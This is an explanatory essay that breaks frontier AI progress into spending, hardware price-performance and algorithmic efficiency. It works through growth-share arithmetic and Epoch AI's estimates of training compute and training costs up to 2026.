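# Spending, Cheaper Hardware and Better Algorithms: Three Sources of Frontier AI Progress

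## What are the three parts, and how do they fit together?

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until the model does well on a large body of examples. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. The total FLOP for a training run is its training compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on an old forecast, puts the training compute of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP. Researchers can often calculate training compute by simple multiplication. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for the image classifiers they studied by multiplying the operations per training image by the number of images and the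 number of passes through them.

Training compute has grown fast among frontier models, the few models with the most training compute at the time of their release. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that training compute for the top five language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020.

Developers can get more out of training by spending more money, buying chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, or finding better algorithms and training data. The first two increase the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. Better algorithms and data produce a more capable model from the same arithmetic, or the same result from less. Comparing how fast the three have grown requires a common measure.

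### From dollars to operations

Two of them fit together in a simple identity:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

A developer who spends $10 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar gets 10²⁵ FLOP. This relationship is true by definition, just as the litres of petrol you get equal the dollars you spend times the litres per dollar. Both spending and FLOP per dollar need care, because people measure them in more than one way.

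Training spending here means the cost of hardware use and energy for the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes experiments, failed runs and salaries. Chips usually outlast a single run, so only part of their purchase price, the amortised cost, counts. If a run uses up a tenth of the chips' useful life, a tenth of their price counts.

Epoch AI traces the growth of training compute to more chips working in parallel, longer training and better processors, and a table in the Astral Codex Ten post multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and run length as separate factors. Under amortised cost, spending already includes run length, because a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips uses up twice as much of their life and costs twice as much. An analyst who counts the purchase price of the whole cluster has to include run length separately. Two analysts who agree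 on the facts of a training run can therefore report different growth in "spending".

FLOP per dollar is the hardware's price-performance. The usual statistic is FLOP/s per dollar, a chip's peak performance divided by its purchase price. Multiplying this by the seconds in the chip's useful life and by its utilisation, the fraction of peak speed it reaches in practice, gives the FLOP per dollar that the identity requires. For example, a hypothetical chip that costs $30,000, has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, lasts four years (about 126 million seconds) and runs at 40% utilisation delivers roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, excluding electricity. Peak and realised price-performance grow at the same rate as long as lifetimes, utilisation and energy's share of the total cost stay constant. When these change, the measured growth of spending multiplied by the measured growth of price-performance will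 no longer equal the measured growth of compute.

The spending term also includes some scientific progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that a researcher with a deadline is limited both by how many chips she can afford and by how many she can usefully apply to one problem at once. Research into training on many chips loosened the second limit, but the resulting growth appears in the identity as spending.

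### Growth factors and shares

As an invented example, if spending grows 4× in one year and FLOP per dollar grows 2×, training compute grows 8×, because the growth factors multiply.

How much of that growth belongs to spending? Percentages give a bad answer. Spending rose by 300% and FLOP per dollar by 100%, which adds up to 400%, but compute rose by 700%. The missing 300 points come from the extra dollars buying at the better rate, and there is no good reason to hand them to either side. Logarithms remove the difficulty, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. An easy way to see it is to count doublings. Spending doubled twice, FLOP per dollar doubled once, and compute doubled three times. Spending therefore has a growth share of two thirds and price-performance a growth share of one third. In general:

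growth share of a factor = log(yearly growth of the factor) ÷ log(yearly growth of the total)

The base of the logarithm makes no difference, provided it is the same above and below.

Papers in this literature report growth rates in several units. A yearly growth factor of *g* is equivalent to a doubling time of 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g* months, or to log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude (factors of ten, often "OOMs") per year. A doubling time of *T* months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/*T*).

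| Yearly factor | Yearly increase | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 49% | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| 2× | 100% | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 4× | 300% | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 900% | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

The 1.49× row matches Epoch AI's figures for chip performance per dollar since 2023, and the 5× row matches its figures for frontier training compute since 2020. Epoch AI publishes both in all these units.

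Orders of magnitude are the most convenient unit here because they add. Doubling times are the easiest to misread. Halving a doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so when the doubling time falls from six months to three, growth rises from 4× a year to 16×. Doubling times also don't add. In the invented example, spending doubles every 6 months and price-performance every 12, so compute doubles every 4. Percentages can mislead too, though less seriously, since a quantity that grows by 200% a year triples rather than doubles.

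### From operations to results

Spending and chip prices determine how much arithmetic a developer can buy, but not what that arithmetic achieves. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Much of that drop came from classifiers that needed fewer operations to reach the same accuracy, since chips did not become two hundred times cheaper in four years.

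Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and training data reduce the compute that a fixed capability requires. If a task took 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020 and takes 10²³ FLOP with later ones, algorithmic efficiency has grown 10×. The name is a little unfortunate because it leaves out data. An Epoch AI essay on software progress includes data in the definition and argues that better data may be responsible for most of the gain.

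Multiplying by this factor gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is measured in operations of the base year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms. Hernandez and Brown imagine researchers who scale up an earlier year's models until they match current ones, using more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute they would need is the effective compute of the current models. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses effective compute as its core input.

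Now add algorithms to the invented example, and let algorithmic efficiency grow 2× in the same year. Effective compute grows 16×, or four doublings.

| | Yearly growth | Doublings | Share of growth in training compute | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4× | 2 | two thirds | one half |
| FLOP per dollar | 2× | 1 | one third | one quarter |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2× | 1 | – | one quarter |

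Spending's share of growth fell from two thirds to one half because the total changed, even though spending itself did not fall. A share of growth means little unless the reader knows which total it refers to, and this applies to published shares too. For example, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a best guess of 6.3× a year for software alongside 4.5× a year for training compute, which makes software's share of their combined growth 55%.

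### Why algorithmic efficiency is a different kind of quantity

The two equations look misleadingly alike. A developer with complete records could find its spending in invoices and its operation count in machine logs, then divide operations by dollars to get FLOP per dollar. Outsiders must estimate these figures, sometimes badly, but complete records would contain the correct values.

No log records algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues bring out the difference in their formal model. Price-performance converts an investment *i* in dollars into a compute budget *b* in operations, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency converts the budget into performance *p*, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where performance is something like accuracy on a test set. Performance has no natural unit in common with operations. To get a factor that one can multiply by, one has to compare two sets of methods and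 find the number *A* for which

new methods with *b* operations perform as well as old methods with *A* × *b* operations

That number is the algorithmic efficiency of the new methods. To estimate it, researchers collect a measure of capability, the training compute and the dates for several models, then fit a line or a statistical model to the data. The Epoch AI essay describes it as how far an innovation shifts the whole curve of capability against compute. This description assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that the same *A* applies at every scale, which the essay calls oversimplified.

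The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the capability being measured. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled about every 16 months in image classification and about every 6 months in one comparison of translation systems. We would not expect the price of a chip to depend on which of these tasks it was used for.

Some improvements could count as either hardware or algorithmic progress. Chips run faster when they use numbers with fewer digits, and Pilz and colleagues report that these low-precision formats have raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten. They count this gain as hardware progress, but note that some advances need both hardware and software breakthroughs. Hernandez and Brown likewise exclude lower precision and better chip utilisation from their measure of algorithmic progress. These choices are sensible, but a different classification could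 move some growth from one category to the other.

### Where the split comes from

Forecasters wanted progress split into these three parts. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020. She posted the work that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. To turn the compute requirement into a date, she had to estimate when somebody could afford that much compute, so she forecast algorithmic progress, the price of compute and willingness to spend separately. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, she says that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on.

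In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, also for Open Philanthropy, effective compute in the largest training run equals software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP. Because the three quantities are multiplied, their logarithmic growth rates add, which makes rough forecasts easy. In Davidson's simplest version, AI must cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute, and the three quantities together supply half an order of magnitude a year, so the crossing takes eight years. Davidson acknowledges that the framework leaves out data and training environments as separate inputs and treats every algorithmic advance as a saving of compute.

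A few months before Cotra's draft, Hernandez and Brown had applied the same accounting to the past. Training compute in the largest experiments had grown 300,000× between 2012 and 2018, which they attributed to Moore's law (the steady improvement of chips) and to increased spending, with more chips run in parallel. Over the same years, the image classifiers they studied had become 25× more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, and algorithms account for about a fifth of it on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative and thought 25× was too low because it misses the gain when a new method first makes a capability practical. They suggested that such gains might be worth a factor of 100 or more. A further 100× would raise the share of algorithms from a fifth to nearly two fifths, with spending and chips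 unchanged.

### Growth shares and capability

A growth share of one quarter is a share of the growth in effective compute, not of the credit for what the new models can do. Suppose that effective compute grows 16×, as in the example, and that a model which used to fail a law exam now passes. Without the doubling from algorithms, or without the doubling from chips, effective compute would be half as large. Either loss might be enough to make the model fail again. In that case both doublings were necessary for the pass, and no fixed fraction of it can be credited to either. Growth shares also don't show why each source grew. If a firm spends more because chips have become a better buy, the whole increase is still counted as spending.

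Effective compute only loosely predicts capability. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as a model's test score on the task it was trained for, from capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world, and note that capabilities may appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly. Performance can also reach a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Training one with a thousand times the effective compute would barely improve its accuracy, even though one could still calculate exactly how much each of the three sources contributed to the increase in effective compute.

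## How fast has training compute at the frontier grown?

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Most published growth rates come from Epoch AI's database, which lists 3,731 models and gives training compute for 1,429 of them (38%).

### Estimating a single run

An estimator can count operations or count chips. Counting operations starts from the size of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

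training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same text several times, every pass counts toward training compute. For models that send each token through only part of the network, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the database, counts only that part.

Counting chips starts from the cluster:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

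Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2 70B, a 2023 language model, for Epoch AI to estimate its training compute both ways. Counting operations from its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Using chip time instead, 1.72 million hours on chips with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within 10% of the first estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because estimating from chip time usually involves guessing the utilisation, which is typically between 30% and 50% in large runs. The database records utilisation for only 63 models.

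Much less information is available for closed models. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A cost-based estimate assumes how much compute a dollar buys, so it isn't independent evidence of how much compute growth came from spending and how much from better price-performance. When even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, but it warns against using those figures to study how compute affects benchmarks.

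Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates by how uncertain they are. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for a "Confident" estimate, 10 for a "Likely" one and about 31 for a "Speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is "Speculative", so its interval, taken literally, runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Growth rates are less uncertain than this suggests. Fitting a line through many models largely cancels random errors, and the remaining errors have less effect over a long period. Suppose estimates show compute growing 10,000-fold at 5× a year, but the recent estimates are all three times too high while the old ones are correct. True growth would then be about 4.1× a year. If the recent estimates were ten times too high, it would be about 3.3×. An error shared by all recent models is plausible because most closed models are recent.

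### The published growth rates

| Source | Models | Window | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) | Selected large runs | 2012–2018 | about 10× | – |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× |
| Epoch AI | Top 10 by compute | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
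| Epoch AI | Top 10 by compute | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Epoch AI | Top 10 language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

OpenAI's figure, a doubling every 3.4 months, is now mainly of historical interest. It described a 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. With AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, that puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10²³. The list that accompanies Epoch AI's estimate for notable models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than two hundred times less. The difference is most likely due to the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Epoch AI observed in 2024 that simulating these games took most of the program's training compute, and the lower figure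 appears to leave them out. The choice of what counts as training can therefore change an estimate by two orders of magnitude, as it appears to for the model at the end of OpenAI's trend.

"Notable" models are those with many citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or wide use. Many of them are small, so their trend describes the field rather than its frontier. Epoch AI's headline growth rate for their training compute is 4.4× a year. The regression published beneath it gives 4.7×, a difference well within the uncertainty.

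Training compute for language models grew much faster after 2017 than for the rest of the field because language models started far behind. Around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind, and their growth slowed to about 5× a year. The 9.5× trend includes this catch-up period, so extending it would overstate later growth.

Growth in the top 10 also slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had until then scaled up by using computing capacity that already existed, while runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. It has little confidence in this explanation or in the exact rates. The table's 4.2× excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. The preferred fit gives 3.3× when both are included.

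The estimates of frontier compute growth since 2020 lie between 4× and 5× a year. As a check against individual models, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4× a year predicts 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5× predicts 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵, falls between the two. Over five years the gap between 4× and 5× compounds to a factor of three, no more than the permitted error on a single "Confident" estimate, so it would be hard to tell which rate is right.

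### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, training time, performance per chip and utilisation. To see which of these has grown, Epoch AI studied 63 models released since 2018, each in the top 10 by training compute when it came out. It excluded models made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one, and fitted an exponential trend to each factor. The growth shares below are shares of the growth in the product of the three factors.

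| | Yearly growth | 80% interval | Growth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Peak performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | – | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | – |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The product is about an eighth lower than the directly measured growth factor. Rising utilisation could account for some of this. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had data and the interval includes zero growth. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing records. It knows the chip count for some models and the training time for others, so each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. When it multiplied the three factors for each model that had all three on record,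 the product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×. This is good evidence for the missing-data explanation, but it is slightly less independent than it looks, because where Epoch AI had estimated a model's compute by counting chips, it had multiplied the same three numbers by a utilisation rate.

The ranking of the factors is less certain, because the intervals for chip numbers and training time overlap. The results also depend somewhat on the choice of models. Among the top 5, the share attributed to chip numbers rises to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip performance to 1.6× a year. A smooth yearly rate is a simplification, since performance jumps with each new generation of chips, but the average growth hardly changed when Epoch AI fitted steps instead.

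A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, agrees reasonably well. It finds that the computing power devoted to a frontier run has grown about 2.4× a year among 42 top-5 language models since 2020. Computing power here means the number of chips multiplied by performance per chip, and the three-way split's figures for those two factors also multiply to about 2.4 (1.69 × 1.41). However, the split describes top-10 models since 2018, so applying its shares to the 5× growth of language models since 2020 assumes that the mix has stayed the same.

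### From chips to dollars

This split is by physical quantities, so it doesn't match the split between spending and price-performance. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by training time, grew about 2.6× a year and account for about 73% of the growth in the product of chips, time and chip speed. If the cost of a chip-hour had stayed constant, spending would also have grown 2.6× a year, and the whole 1.41× from faster chips would count as price-performance.

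But newer chips cost more. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a chip-hour rises 15% a year. Spending then grows 2.6 × 1.15, or about 3× a year, and computation per dollar grows 1.41 ÷ 1.15, or about 1.23×. Total compute grows at the same rate as before, but spending's share of that growth rises from 73% to 84%. As long as chip-hours are getting more expensive, spending's share is at least 73% and price-performance's share is at most 27%.

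Those limits apply to amortised cost. If we instead measure spending by the purchase price of the whole cluster, its growth includes only the 1.69× from extra chips and any rise in their price, not the 1.53× from longer runs.

Part of the 1.41× comes from lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI takes each chip's peak speed in the format the developer used, and in this period developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The database counts an operation as one FLOP in either format.

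### What happened after mid-2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only three of the notable models that Epoch AI lists up to September 2025 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 4, xAI's earlier Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10²⁶). Because two of the three are xAI models, the top of the curve depends heavily on one company.

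The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 also depends on a single chain of inference. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed how far xAI had scaled it up, which gave 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the usual 30–50% utilisation, that many hours would yield between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would require 57% utilisation or some use of faster 8-bit arithmetic.

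High chip utilisation is harder to assume for Grok 4 because of how xAI trained it. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as it had for Grok 3. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips run at much lower utilisation when generating answers than in ordinary training. This doesn't make the published estimate unreasonable, but I would not be surprised if the true value were as low as half of it.

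Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

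Epoch AI's explanation concerns how developers divide compute between the two stages of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training refines its behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so effective that, by a rough estimate, a developer could use a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more post-training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

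Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, not just GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. By then, the models with the most compute and the models with the best performance overlapped only partly, and the 5× trend describes the first group.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary because reinforcement learning compute was growing so fast that it would soon fill the whole training budget. Further growth would then require larger runs. Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since appeared, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked it first on a combined index of benchmark results in September 2026. But public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026 are few and speculative, so outsiders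 cannot reliably check the forecast. Grok 4 is the largest known run, but there may well have been a larger one.

Capacity for a larger training run existed. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs each month by December 2025. Twenty such runs take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so three months at that site would have provided more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

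Companies' total computing capacity has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.2 million). A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), gives 1.64 million. However, a company's capacity can grow without its largest training run growing, because the chips also serve customers and run experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

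Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026 still shows frontier training compute growing 5× a year since 2020, with a total rise of about 10,000-fold. At that rate, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, so one that began at the start of 2020 would end in autumn 2025. This fits a trend line based mostly on models released before then. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.2× a year. Growth of 5× a year after Grok 4 would have brought the largest run to about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late September 2026. If Grok 4 was still the largest run at that point, average growth since GPT-3 had fallen to 3.2× a year.

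## How fast has spending on training grown?

Developers disclose the cost of a training run even less often than its compute, so estimates of spending growth also come from outsiders. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used a detailed cost model and found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Epoch AI's dashboard now gives 3.5× a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies spending by about 80 and the second by about 525. Most of the difference between the two rates seems to come from which years and models each estimate covers.

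### Pricing a training run

In their model, Cottier and colleagues start with the purchase price of the hardware, which includes the chips, the rest of each server (processors, memory and the links between chips) and the network that joins the servers into a cluster. They then count the value this hardware loses during a training run as a cost of that run.

Hardware loses value mainly because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Cottier and colleagues take this improvement to be 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip that is a year old is worth about 72% of its original price:

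value at start of run = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

At that rate, hardware in use loses value at about 32% a year (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

hardware cost of run ≈ value per chip at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Electricity is an additional cost, which depends on the servers' power rating, the average share of that power they draw, the overhead for cooling and the price of industrial electricity.

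BLOOM-176B, an open language model from 2022, is a good example because its developers published its hardware use, which was 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The paper lists an A100 at $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network gives about $30,600 per chip. If the chips had been available for a year and a half when training began, each was worth about $18,900 at that point. The run used 133 chip-years, so at a depreciation rate of 0.32 per year, the hardware cost is $18,900 × 133 × 0.32, or roughly $800,000.

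If each chip's share of a server is rated at 0.8 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $70,000, using the paper's figures for average draw (75%) and cooling overhead (25%). That brings the total to just under $900,000. Cottier and colleagues give $0.8 million for this run in one place and $900,000 in another.

Two open models provide a rough check on these estimates. The whole BLOOM project had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. The cost model's estimate is about a quarter too low. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log implies $1.98 million, while the cost model gives $700,000, which is almost two thirds too low. Two models are a small sample, and because both are open, they are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are for a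 closed model such as GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put the 90% interval for a run on Nvidia chips at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. An error that affects all models by the same factor would leave the growth rate unchanged.

The most expensive runs in the study are GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. A ratio of this size follows from the formula. Hardware that has been available for a year and a half is worth about 62% of its purchase price, and a three-month run uses up about 8% of that remaining value, or about 5% of the purchase price.

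On average, chips account for 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. An estimate based only on chip prices would therefore leave out more than half of the cost.

### Growth of 2.4× a year

The 2.4× comes from 41 models that were among the top 10 by training compute when they came out, the latest of them at the end of 2023. Cottier and colleagues also fitted trends to other measures of cost:

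| Measure of cost | Models | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware depreciation and energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

The study first appeared in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covered 45 models and found a growth rate of 2.6× for cloud rental. Its main result was the same 2.4×, though with a 95% interval of 2.0–3.1×.

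The rental method multiplies chip-hours by what a cloud company would have charged for them, usually with a discount for a three-year commitment. Its cost estimates are about twice as high on average as the other method's. This makes sense because a cloud company's price has to cover more than the hardware, and developers often own their chips or negotiate private deals. The two methods' agreement on growth is reassuring about the price of a chip-hour, but it can't confirm the number of chip-hours because both methods use the same estimates of that number.

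Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI, are the weakest part of the data because Google rents them out but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. For the 2021 version, Cottier and colleagues estimated that making one cost about $2,200 and that an Nvidia chip of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200. This estimate is why Gemini Ultra appears cheaper than GPT-4 despite using more than twice the compute. Leaving out the models with estimated TPU costs raises the estimated growth in spending from 2.4× to 3.0× a year, a difference that Cottier and colleagues find statistically significant.

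By contrast, the assumed rate of depreciation hardly affects the estimated growth rate. Using 0.10 or 0.18 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.14 changes the average cost by 15% or less and leaves the trend about the same. Counting the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 barely changes the trend either.

The growth in the purchase price of the hardware is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Training runs have become longer, so the amortised cost should have grown faster than the purchase price, but the two grew at about the same rate. Cottier and colleagues cite growth in training time of 1.2× a year. Dividing the 2.4× annual growth in amortised cost by 1.2× gives an expected growth of 2.0× for the purchase price, compared with the measured 2.5×. Cottier and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences between the sets of models. Epoch AI found faster growth in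 training time, 1.53× a year, among top-10 models since 2018, which would reduce the expected growth to 1.6×.

The growth rates for chip-hours and cost also don't reliably show whether a chip-hour has become cheaper. Chip-hours grew about 2.6× a year in that same Epoch AI sample, slightly faster than the 2.4× for cost. This difference would imply a falling price per chip-hour, even though newer chips have higher prices. But 2.6× lies well within the interval for cost growth, and the two rates come from different studies whose samples cover different years.

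### Where 3.5× comes from

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5× a year, but gives no sample, time window or uncertainty interval for this rate. Epoch AI also has a page with a table of training costs for individual models. The text above the table still gives 2.4× a year, while the page's title, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), implies growth of 2.8× a year.

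The table itself goes a long way towards explaining the three rates. Epoch AI lists the estimated cost of 59 models released between September 2016 and July 2025, in 2023 dollars and mostly rounded to one digit. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these costs gives different growth rates for different parts of the table:

| Models included | Number | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| All models, 2016–2023 | 51 | 2.4× |
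| All models, 2016–2025 | 59 | 2.7× |
| Language models, 2020–2025 | 33 | 4.0× |

The first row reproduces the published 2.4× a year, so that rate appears to describe the models up to the end of 2023. With eight models from 2024 and 2025 added, spending doubles about every eight months. Restricting the table to language models since 2020, for which Epoch AI reports compute growth of 5× a year, raises spending growth to about 4× a year. A simple 90% interval for this rate is about 3.1× to 5.2×, which includes 3.5× and excludes 2.4×.

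The longer trend is flatter partly because some early game-playing systems were expensive for their time. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is listed at $600,000 in 2017, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, at $4 million in 2019. GPT-3 cost half as much as OpenAI Five. A trend that starts with language models in 2020 leaves out these earlier systems.

So 3.5× is most likely a rate for recent language models. It also fits the dashboard's other figures. If compute grows 5× a year and spending grows 3.5×, the computation each dollar buys must grow about 1.43× a year, which is close to the 1.49× Epoch AI reports for chips since 2023. This agreement would be weaker evidence if Epoch AI calculated the 3.5× by dividing compute growth by price-performance growth.

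Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) openly used that shortcut. It combined training compute with price-performance data for graphics chips and found that training costs grew about 3.2× a year (0.5 orders of magnitude) across 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022. Such an estimate can't test whether spending and price-performance together account for the growth of compute, because it is calculated on the assumption that they do.

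The table's rate of about 4× depends somewhat on individual models. It falls to 3.8× without Grok 4 and to 3.7× without LUKE, a 2020 language model with an estimated cost of $4,000. The data also become very sparse towards the end, with only one model after August 2024.

### The costliest known run

Another way to measure growth is to follow only the most expensive run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database up to each month. That cost rose roughly tenfold from March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, to July 2026. This is about 2× a year, well below 3.5× and somewhat below 2.4×.

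This rate is slow because Poleg's chart runs to July 2026, but Epoch AI's table lists nothing after Grok 4, released in July 2025, so the record cost does not change in the chart's final year. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million and Grok 4 an estimated $500 million, a 12.5-fold rise in 2.3 years, or about 3.0× a year. Spreading the same rise over the whole period to July 2026 reduces growth to 2.1× a year.

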